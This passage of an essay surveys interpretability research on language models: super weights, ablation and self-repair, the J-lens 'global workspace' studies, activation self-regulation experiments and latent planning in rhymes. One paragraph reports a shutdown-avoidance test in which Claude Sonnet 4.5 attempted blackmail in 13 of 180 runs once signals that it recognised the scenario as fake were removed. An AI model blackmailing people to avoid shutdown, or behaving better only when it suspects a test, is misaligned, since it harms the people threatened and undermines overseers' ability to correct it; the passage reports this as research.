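Some parts have far larger effects than Liu's neurons but don't select anything. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed a single weight, one number among billions, and the model could no longer generate text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by three orders of magnitude. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The model's accuracy on test questions fell to chance.

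Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They set the published super weights to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B's accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, because a model can still rank four given answers when it can no longer write.

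They also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes every time. The importance of these weights therefore doesn't depend on the subject of the text.

Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone in five further models, and removing them had no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that the collapse is not universal. But they changed the selection method as well as the models, so those five may have super weights that the search missed. The result does show that a large weight is not necessarily important.

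Liu proposes that the super weight sets a scale that the rest of the computation relies on. It accounts for 95 to 99 per cent of the length of the residual stream at the first token of a text, and 3 to 12 per cent at the positions where the model is generating new text. Removing it turns answers on every subject into the same kind of repetitive text.

Apple, where several of Yu's co-authors work, describes super weights as having a "disproportionate influence on an LLM's overall functionality". That is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for a statement about control. A vending machine's power supply has the same kind of influence, as did the transistors whose loss stopped all three games on the 6502. Liu's language neuron has a much smaller effect but is better described as a switch, because both of its outcomes are usable text.

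Mixture-of-experts models may have an equivalent on a larger scale. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial to the forward pass of several open models. Even if a model can't run without these experts, they may not select anything.

### Two heads and a chain

Ablating the super weight has an enormous effect, even though the weight doesn't control what the model does. Ablation can also have no effect when a part matters a great deal, as two small examples show.

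Suppose a model gives the right answer if that answer's score is at least 2, and two attention heads each add 3 to the score, for a total of 6. Removing either head leaves 3, which is still enough, so a researcher who removes heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But removing both leaves 0, and the model no longer gives the right answer.

Suppose three parts work in sequence. The first detects a name, the second copies it to the end of the sentence, and the third raises its score. Removing any one of them breaks the answer completely, so the same researcher, using the same method, finds three parts that each seem to control the answer.

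Neither system contains a controller, since nothing in them compares a result with a target. The number of "controllers" that ablation finds depends on how the parts are connected. It finds none in the system with parallel parts, because the others still do the job when one is removed, and three in the system with parts in series, because removing any one of them stops the system from working.

Removing parts in pairs would reveal the two heads, but testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is small, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

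### Backup heads

Both arrangements occur in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In 99.3 per cent of such sentences, the model gives the name that appears once (here "Mary") a higher probability than the repeated name.

The circuit has 26 heads. Along its main path, some heads act at the second "John" and register that this name has occurred before. Four others, the S-inhibition heads, read that information and write to the stream at the end of the sentence. Their output changes the query vectors of three "name mover" heads, so that these attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", which they copy to the output.

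The S-inhibition heads are a better example of one component determining what others do than most parts with grander names. Wang and colleagues replaced only the signal from these heads to the name movers' queries, and this shifted what the name movers attended to. But the S-inhibition heads depend just as much on earlier heads, and no head is at the top of this chain.

Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name belongs there, but not which name. When they removed the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. The researchers called these heads backup name movers, and remarked that the structure an experimenter finds in the model changes once some components are removed.

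Simple arithmetic could explain why a later head compensates when an earlier one is removed. Suppose the later head always adds 3 minus whatever the earlier head wrote. Normally the earlier head writes 3 and the later one adds 0. With the earlier head gone, the later one adds 3. The later head follows the same rule in both cases, so no part of the model detects a failure and sends in a replacement, though the word "backup" suggests that one does.

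This case differs from the two heads that each add 3, because the backup contributes nothing until the other head is missing. Researchers could tell the cases apart by recording both heads' contributions in a normal run, but not by removing the heads one at a time.

The feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small are redundant as well. In early checks, Wang and colleagues could remove any one of them except the first, and the model still did the task well. When they removed all the blocks after the first, the model could not do the task. The circuit also has two attention heads that lower the correct name's score, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

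### The Hydra effect and the layers that undo each other

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers. When they ablated an attention layer, later parts of the model made up for some of the loss. They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Researchers now usually call it self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

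McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to separate self-repair from something that looks identical under ablation. An early part outputs $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later part adds a correction $f$:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

In erasure, the later part always cancels the earlier one, so $f = -x$. In self-repair, $f = 0$ when $x = u$, and $f = u$ when the earlier part is knocked out.

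If the input is 3, the output under erasure is $3 - 3 = 0$, and after ablation it is $0 - 0 = 0$. Under self-repair, the output is $3 + 0 = 3$, and after ablation it is $0 + 3 = 3$. Removing the early part doesn't change the output in either case, but the output contains information from the input only under self-repair, both before and after ablation. To tell the cases apart, researchers must vary the input and check whether the output changes too.

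*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found something like partial erasure in undamaged models. It compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition pointed partly against the one before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and a low of −0.4. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, two random vectors would almost never have a cosine as far from zero as −0.1. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the effect, so findings from GPT-2 may not carry over to the other families in this respect.

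The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training continued. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's addition before the next layer read it. The next layer opposed larger additions more strongly, almost in proportion to their size. When they removed the addition entirely, the next layer in some cases pushed in the direction of what was missing, which is consistent with self-repair. They warn that such an extreme change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate mechanism may produce the compensation.

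The opposition is selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer by a linear map and measured how it responds along different directions. A response of −1 cancels what the previous layer added along that direction, and a response of 0.5 increases it by half. Along the 50 directions in which the previous layer's addition was strongest, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the layer was cancelling some components and strengthening others. Those directions hold only a little over 15 per cent of the addition's variance, so the finding covers only its strongest components.

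They suggest that a layer "proposes" several candidate meanings and the next layer, after gathering more context, "rejects" the wrong ones. For the last three digits of 1,808,202, the candidates might be hundreds, thousands and millions. They say they did not test this idea.

A layer that opposes changes to the stream somewhat resembles a thermostat. But within a single pass, it acts only once and never receives the result of its action as input. That result goes to the next layer, which has different weights. If this is regulation, it consists of many small local corrections, and no single part controls the whole.

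The correction may also make single directions look weaker than they are. Earlier researchers had to raise features to as much as ten times their highest natural value before steering worked well. Patrawala and colleagues propose that the increase has to overwhelm the next layer's correction, which starts to weaken once the previous layer's addition has more than doubled. If they are right, the size of the increase needed to change a behaviour depends partly on how strongly other layers counteract it, so it is a poor measure of how much a direction normally contributes.

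### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tests the assumption that the best place to change a fact in a model is the part that stores it. The paper locates facts by causal tracing, a form of patching. Researchers corrupt a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then paste in activations from the uncorrupted prompt at one place after another. They infer that the fact is stored where this restores the answer.

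Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of different feed-forward layers to replace one fact with another. The tracing results did not show which layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

The chain of three parts makes this less surprising. If the first part supplies a name and the last part raises its score, a researcher can change the answer by rewriting the last part, even though the name came from the first. An edit can work anywhere that influences the output. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether a successful edit is evidence of where a behaviour is located. In the chain, a successful edit shows only that the edited part lies on the path to the answer. Liu's success with the language neuron likewise shows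 only that the neuron lies on a path to the output.

Subramanian and colleagues found an even wider gap between how much super weights matter and how useful they are for changing a model. Training only the top 100 super weights in OLMo-1B, chosen here by size, lowered its accuracy on the science test from 60.65 per cent to 25.30 per cent, about what guessing would give. Training 8,192 of them was no better, and adding their immediate neighbours in the matrix didn't help.

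Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.18 per cent. A small coordinated change across the entire matrices raised it to 68.7 per cent. Changing the same number of random weights did no harm, so the damage came from which weights were chosen.

They also looked for new critical positions created by training. After successfully training the model with a similar spread-out change, this time to the attention weights, they froze the 1,000 positions that had changed most and trained again. Accuracy was 62.77 per cent with those positions frozen and 62.72 per cent without freezing. So none of those 1,000 changes was needed to learn the new task, although the model's original weights contain a few numbers it cannot run without.

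## Is a shared workspace a control centre?

Super weights and language neurons are single parts with large effects. A shared workspace would instead affect a network by making the same information available to many parts at once. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have such a workspace. The name "global workspace" can suggest a control centre because it comes from a theory in which a few selected pieces of information reach the whole brain.

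### The theory behind the name

Bernard Baars published global workspace theory in 1988, according to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which contains three commentaries that Anthropic invited. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors, for vision, language, movement and so on, which work in parallel and largely independently. When a piece of information enters the workspace, all of them receive it. Someone who hears a kettle whistle can mention it, walk to the kitchen or work out how long the water has been boiling, because the same information reaches speech, movement and reasoning.

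Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed how neurons could do this. Cells with long fibres, most common in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, amplify one representation and spread it across the cortex. The representation enters the workspace abruptly, in a process they call ignition. About a quarter of a second after a noticeable stimulus, activity suddenly grows and sustains itself, while activity from a fainter stimulus soon dies away. The workspace also has very little capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

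The theory equates being conscious of something with having it in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues borrow only the functional part, which describes what information is available for speech and reasoning, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

No part of the theory described so far is a controller, and its account of selection comes closest to including one. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who wrote the second commentary, list four conditions for a global workspace: specialised modules, a bottleneck, broadcast to every module, and selection that depends on what is already in the workspace. They say the last condition lets the workspace "orchestrate" the modules. The condition requires only that the workspace's current contents affect which contents come next, although the word "orchestrate" suggests a conductor.

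### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues searched for a workspace by looking for information that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose a researcher changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer stream at that position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. For tiny changes, the effect is proportional to the cause:

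$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian matrix. It lists how much each number in the final stream changes for each unit of change in the earlier one. On a single prompt, it mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to require. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text:

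$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average matrix and then treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

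The toy model with only the words "yes" and "oui" shows why the averaging matters. Its neuron adds (4, −1) for each unit by which the second number exceeds 2. Suppose the neuron is active on half the prompts. Adding 1 to the second number then changes the final vector by (4, 0) on those prompts and by (0, 1) on the others, an average of (2, 0.5). Adding 1 to the first number always changes the final vector by (1, 0). For the activation (1, 3), the lens gives

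$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}7\\1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and ranks "yes" first. An older method, the logit lens, reads the activation directly as scores and would pick "oui" by 3 to 1. The toy model's actual answer is "yes".

Each word in the vocabulary thus has its own direction in the stream, its J-lens vector. There are more words than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors could add up to almost any activation. To get something more selective, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors can produce with no negative weights:

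$$h_J = \sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w, \qquad a_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $v_w$ is the J-lens vector for word $w$, $S$ is the chosen set of words and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point. No neuron, head or layer belongs exclusively to the J-space, so "workspace" describes a format for information rather than a part of the network.

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, so the reader has to connect them. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

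### What changes when the contents change

The lens finds words that the model is disposed to say, so some connection with verbal report is built in. Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of a concept's representation mattered for report. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split each concept's activation pattern into a J-space component, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping one concept's J-space component for another's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5 per cent.

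The results on reasoning were less predictable from the method. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify an animal that the text never names. "Spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

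where $V$ holds the two vectors, $V^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, $c$ holds the two amounts and $\sigma$ swaps them. The rest of the activation stays the same. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A workspace should also make one item usable for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to fit China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them doesn't line up with the words for them.

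The experiment most informative about control used passages in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a question about the passage. When they asked which language it was, the model answered "French". Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the country's old currency from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, answers of this kind changed on nearly every trial.

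When asked to continue the passage, however, the model went on writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" was present in the lens during these tasks too, but the swap had almost no effect on them. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still get the language from the passage.

A second experiment partly fills this gap. The same model can break lines at the right width, which requires a running count of characters. Numbers did not appear in the lens while the model did this, and a swap at every position left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the count appeared in the lens, and swapping it changed the answer from 46 to 65.

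Changing the contents of the J-space did not change the language in which the model wrote, as it should have if the J-space controlled that language. By contrast, intervening on Liu's neuron in Qwen3-4B did change the language of the output. The two experiments used different models and interventions, but together they suggest that a model can represent a language for discussion separately from whatever keeps it writing in that language.

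Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token position over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was about to output, so as to disrupt its reasoning rather than its output. Even the heaviest version barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions, however, fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also did much worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Performance on mathematics problems suffered much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then stored what the J-space would otherwise have held.

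This pattern fits the theory's distinction between flexible and automatic processing, but the researchers have no independent way to say in advance which tasks are automatic. They suggest one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need it would then be true whatever the experiments found.

### Capacity, ignition and the missing loops

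Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but they also list several differences from the brain, including capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active above chance at each position, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. However, several vectors can represent one idea, so 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas.

In a later test, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached, so it was apparently representing the category. When the topic changed, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

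The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in activations at every layer tested. This measures the J-space's size and doesn't show whether its influence is large or small. The language swaps changed many answers by altering a small part of the activation, but most of the variance lies outside the supposed control centre.

Ignition was missing from the first draft that Dehaene and Naccache read, and they proposed a way to look for it. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model an artificial blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the input vectors for the two countries, the blend is

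$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

At $\alpha = 0.4$, for instance, the mixture is 40 per cent country A. In early layers, the activation followed this proportion smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply at some value of $\alpha$. This sharp switching begins at the same layer where the lens starts to give coherent readouts.

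The sharp choice resembles ignition, but it appeared in the whole activation as well as in the J-space, so it doesn't show that contents compete to enter the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they see matches ignition in the brain.

Dehaene and Naccache's original theory predicts workspace neurons with a particular shape and location. The J-space has no such units, because its directions run through the same neurons that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache consider this unimportant for whether a machine could have a workspace. It matters more for claims of control, because nobody can point to a component of the model as the workspace.

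They regard the lack of recurrence as a key difference. In the brain, loops between regions keep content active, while a transformer's forward pass runs in one direction. They mention two partial substitutes. Successive layers can act like successive moments, but this does not provide the feedback that a controller needs. Each generated token also returns to the model as input, which does provide that feedback.

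### What "broadcast" means without modules

Butlin and his co-authors separate three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that determine what enters and how it affects the rest. The strongest is that the stream also has the structure described by global workspace theory. They find strong support for the weakest claim and inconclusive evidence for a stream. They think many readers will take the name "global workspace" to mean more than the experiments established, though they don't object to the name.

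If some J-space contents helped with arithmetic and others with creative writing, each through its own pathway, every one of them could pass the tests for report and reasoning without interacting with the others. Together they would be no more unified than all the English-language documents in an office.

The strongest claim requires modules, since the theory defines broadcast as sending the same information to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found modules. A transformer may instead contain many overlapping circuits of different sizes, in which case it isn't clear what would count as "all" the recipients. Even without modules, J-space contents have a broad influence on later computation.

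There is good evidence for that influence. Feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but give no such boost to the write vectors of single neurons. Some attention heads also copy J-lens vectors between positions more strongly and faithfully than they copy other directions. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the top 1 per cent of these heads, the model's rate of reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Its top prediction for the next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they removed random heads.

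Butlin and his co-authors point out that a method which searches for vectors with large effects on later words is likely to find influential ones, even if each works in its own way. They also note that the scores for the attention heads are averages, so a head might carry only some of the contents. A head that copies a vector faithfully is a carrier and could be a bottleneck for reports, but the copying is no evidence that the head selects what is reported.

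### A replication on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. He thinks the main findings replicated, but the results varied a good deal between experiments.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
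|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Dividing the layers into distinct bands | Similar bands, but more of them and less clear |
| Instructing the model to think about something while copying text | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Swapping the unspoken step in a two-step question | Some effect, but swapping the final answer worked better |
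| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The failures involve chains of internal steps, which is where a workspace should be most useful. Nanda thinks his team's mistakes or the weaker model they used could explain them. He suspects that the two-step questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence that the steps really happen in sequence. He finds the Claude results on rhymes and arithmetic convincing, but his own experiments don't yet independently support them.

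Nanda prefers the terms "cognitive space" or "working memory", and takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain. He also suggests why a shared format would develop. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before it can determine which will be useful. Many later circuits might need either fact, so it is efficient to represent "basketball" in the same direction for all of them. Training can gradually produce this agreement, much as programmers settle on a standard interface so that separate programs can exchange data. If he is right, a common format can arise without any part of the network imposing it.

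### A notice board or a head office?

A shared workspace is like a panel in a heating system that shows sensor readings to the boiler, the pump and the alarm. If someone changes the displayed temperature from 17 to 25 degrees, the boiler switches off and the alarm may sound, because each device responds to the new number in its own way. Similarly, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the greeting, the author and the currency to match the new item. "Workspace" describes that result well. "Control centre" would also imply that the J-space determines which circuits respond and what they do, which the swaps didn't test.

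A test that Dehaene and Naccache had suggested comes closer to showing control. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in the later workspace layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it in the earlier layers hardly affected Claude's answers when it was asked for the implied country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was asked for a different one. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people suppress habitual responses.

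The result shows that the early representation is necessary for avoiding the word reliably, but not that it does the suppressing. A separate process could suppress "France" and still fail without the representation, because that process needs the information that France is the answer to avoid.

Some workspace contents may represent a procedure rather than a thing. Nanda's team found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" in Qwen's J-space on puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda's best guess is that they reflect a routine for resolving ambiguity. If they start the routine, they would act somewhat like a command. But removing them had little effect, and he describes the work as preliminary.

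The workspace's contents can also affect a decision without settling it. In tests where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nanda cautions that the removal may stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, which would affect what it writes next. Even if the whole effect came from the J-space, the model still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs.

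The largest gap in the account is how contents are selected for the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism. A question at the start of the prompt has some influence. When the question asked for the part of speech of a passage's next word, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model read the passage. When it asked for the next word itself, the model produced a suitable adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. Training matters too, since an assistant model's J-space contains its assistant character's reactions to a user's message. Saying that "the model decides what to attend to" would not explain the selection, because it reintroduces the homunculus, an inner agent whose own choices would need explaining.

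### Can a model control its own activations?

Gurnee and colleagues list "top-down control" among the properties of human conscious access, meaning people can deliberately bring a thought to mind and dismiss it. To look for a counterpart in Claude, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. "Orange" appeared in the lens halfway through "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied text.

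A concept appeared most often when the model was told to think about it, less often when told to ignore it, and least often when given no instruction. Merely mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. Much of the effect attributed to the model's "top-down control" may therefore come from the word's presence in the prompt.

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, modelled on human neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal from their own brain and learn to change it. They gave a model a score calculated from its activations on a sentence, told it to raise or lower the score, and reported the new value after every turn. They used 42 kinds of score, most chosen so that the connection with the text would be hard to guess.

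Earlier studies had disagreed. Li and colleagues (2025) reported that models could write sentences that produced a requested result. Aoki and colleagues (2026) objected that a model could learn from the conversation which sentences work, without access to its activations. They found no reliable control when the model had to repeat a fixed sentence.

To separate these explanations, Baldelli and colleagues sometimes had a different model write the sentences while they calculated the score from the first model's activations. If access to its own activations helped, a model should move its own score further than an equally skilled model without that access could. On the scale they used, 100 points spans the scores of all but the most extreme 2 per cent of reference sentences. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models moved theirs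 by less than one. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so there was no sign that access to their own activations helped.

The next experiment removed the choice of words. The researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at every turn, so the score could change only if the model processed that sentence differently. They compared each session with control sessions that displayed random scores, and measured

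$$D_t = \tau_t^{\max} - \tau_t^{\min}$$

where $\tau_t^{\max}$ is the average difference between real and random feedback at turn $t$ when the instruction is to raise the score, and $\tau_t^{\min}$ is the same difference when it is to lower it. If real feedback leaves the score 1 point higher under the first instruction and 0.8 points lower under the second, $D_t$ is 1.8. A drift that is the same under both instructions cancels out.

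After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest $D_t$, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven models were all within 0.2 points of zero. Three models thus seem to have a faint ability to regulate their activations using feedback. This is closer to a thermostat than anything in the J-space experiments, because the instruction sets a direction and the score measures the result. But the researchers supplied the sensor, and the experiment doesn't identify which part of the model responds.

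These small effects don't contradict the citrus experiment. "Think about oranges" names the content that should appear, whereas most of Baldelli and colleagues' scores measured directions or patterns with no obvious name, and none was chosen from the J-space. The models, at 9 to 32 billion parameters, were also smaller than Claude. Gurnee and colleagues report that instructions like theirs couldn't change the model's representation of a text outside the J-space, which would fit weak control over arbitrary directions.

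Kowalski and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Baldelli and colleagues, used probes to detect concepts and found that nearly every model made a named concept more detectable when told to think about it. When told not to, the models reduced its detectability to about the level found when nobody mentioned it. They suppressed the concept better than Claude did in the J-lens experiments, though the detection methods differ. Using a J-lens vector as the score in the fixed-sentence sessions would test whether models can regulate verbalizable contents through feedback, without anyone naming the content.

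## Do plans, goals or personas run the model?

A shared workspace makes information available but doesn't determine how the network uses it. A plan, goal or persona might do that, and could unify a model's behaviour even if no single neuron or attention head contained it. In human life, plans, goals and personas belong to someone, so these words can also suggest an inner agent that nobody has found.

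### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might write most of a line of verse before it represents the last word internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers trained a stand-in for the model's feed-forward blocks, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then checked what they had traced by changing the activations of those features in the original model.

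Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" earlier in the line, through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention at any other token had no effect.

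Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the stand-in lacks features for some of the planned words. They also found no separate planner. The plan is an ordinary representation of a word, active before the model writes the word. The "green" feature, for instance, is active wherever the word "green" appears, even misspelled.

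Whether other models do this depends partly on what counts as planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has a representation that causes it to write a specific later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin" later. That alone isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

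The largest Qwen-3 model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, met both conditions on a very short task. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active at "is", and switching such features off made the model worse at choosing "an".

On couplets, the same family of models mostly failed the second condition. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhymes without the intervention. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. Their tracing suggests a simpler process: features that mark the approaching end of the second line make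 the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it uses. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 63 per cent of the time at the best layer (an average over just five pairs of prompts). The other models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Nanda had also failed to replicate planned rhymes in a Qwen model.

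In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call implicit planning a universal mechanism, after steering 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B completed a couplet about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". However, they chose the best position for each steering vector, and the last word of the first line was where steering worked consistently. Changing the representation of that word is close to changing the word itself, so the new rhyme may not have replaced one the model had already chosen.

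Their evidence for backward planning is harder to dismiss. They gave each model the second line it had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to supply the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Subject matter may explain part of this, since a poem whose first line ends in "light" is more likely to continue with something about the night.

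Ma and Rui traced how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the closest open-model match to Haiku. Replacing the output of any one attention head had no measurable effect, and replacing three together had almost none, but replacing five changed the rhyme 46 per cent of the time. A stricter test, which changed only what the five heads read from the rhyme word, changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time. Together, these heads are a bottleneck for the rhyme because they copy a sound from one position to another. The sound they copy depends on the first line.

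### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Games make planning easier to study because researchers can work out which future moves are best. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program also uses ordinary code to search through possible moves, but they removed that search and had the network choose in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker version could not.

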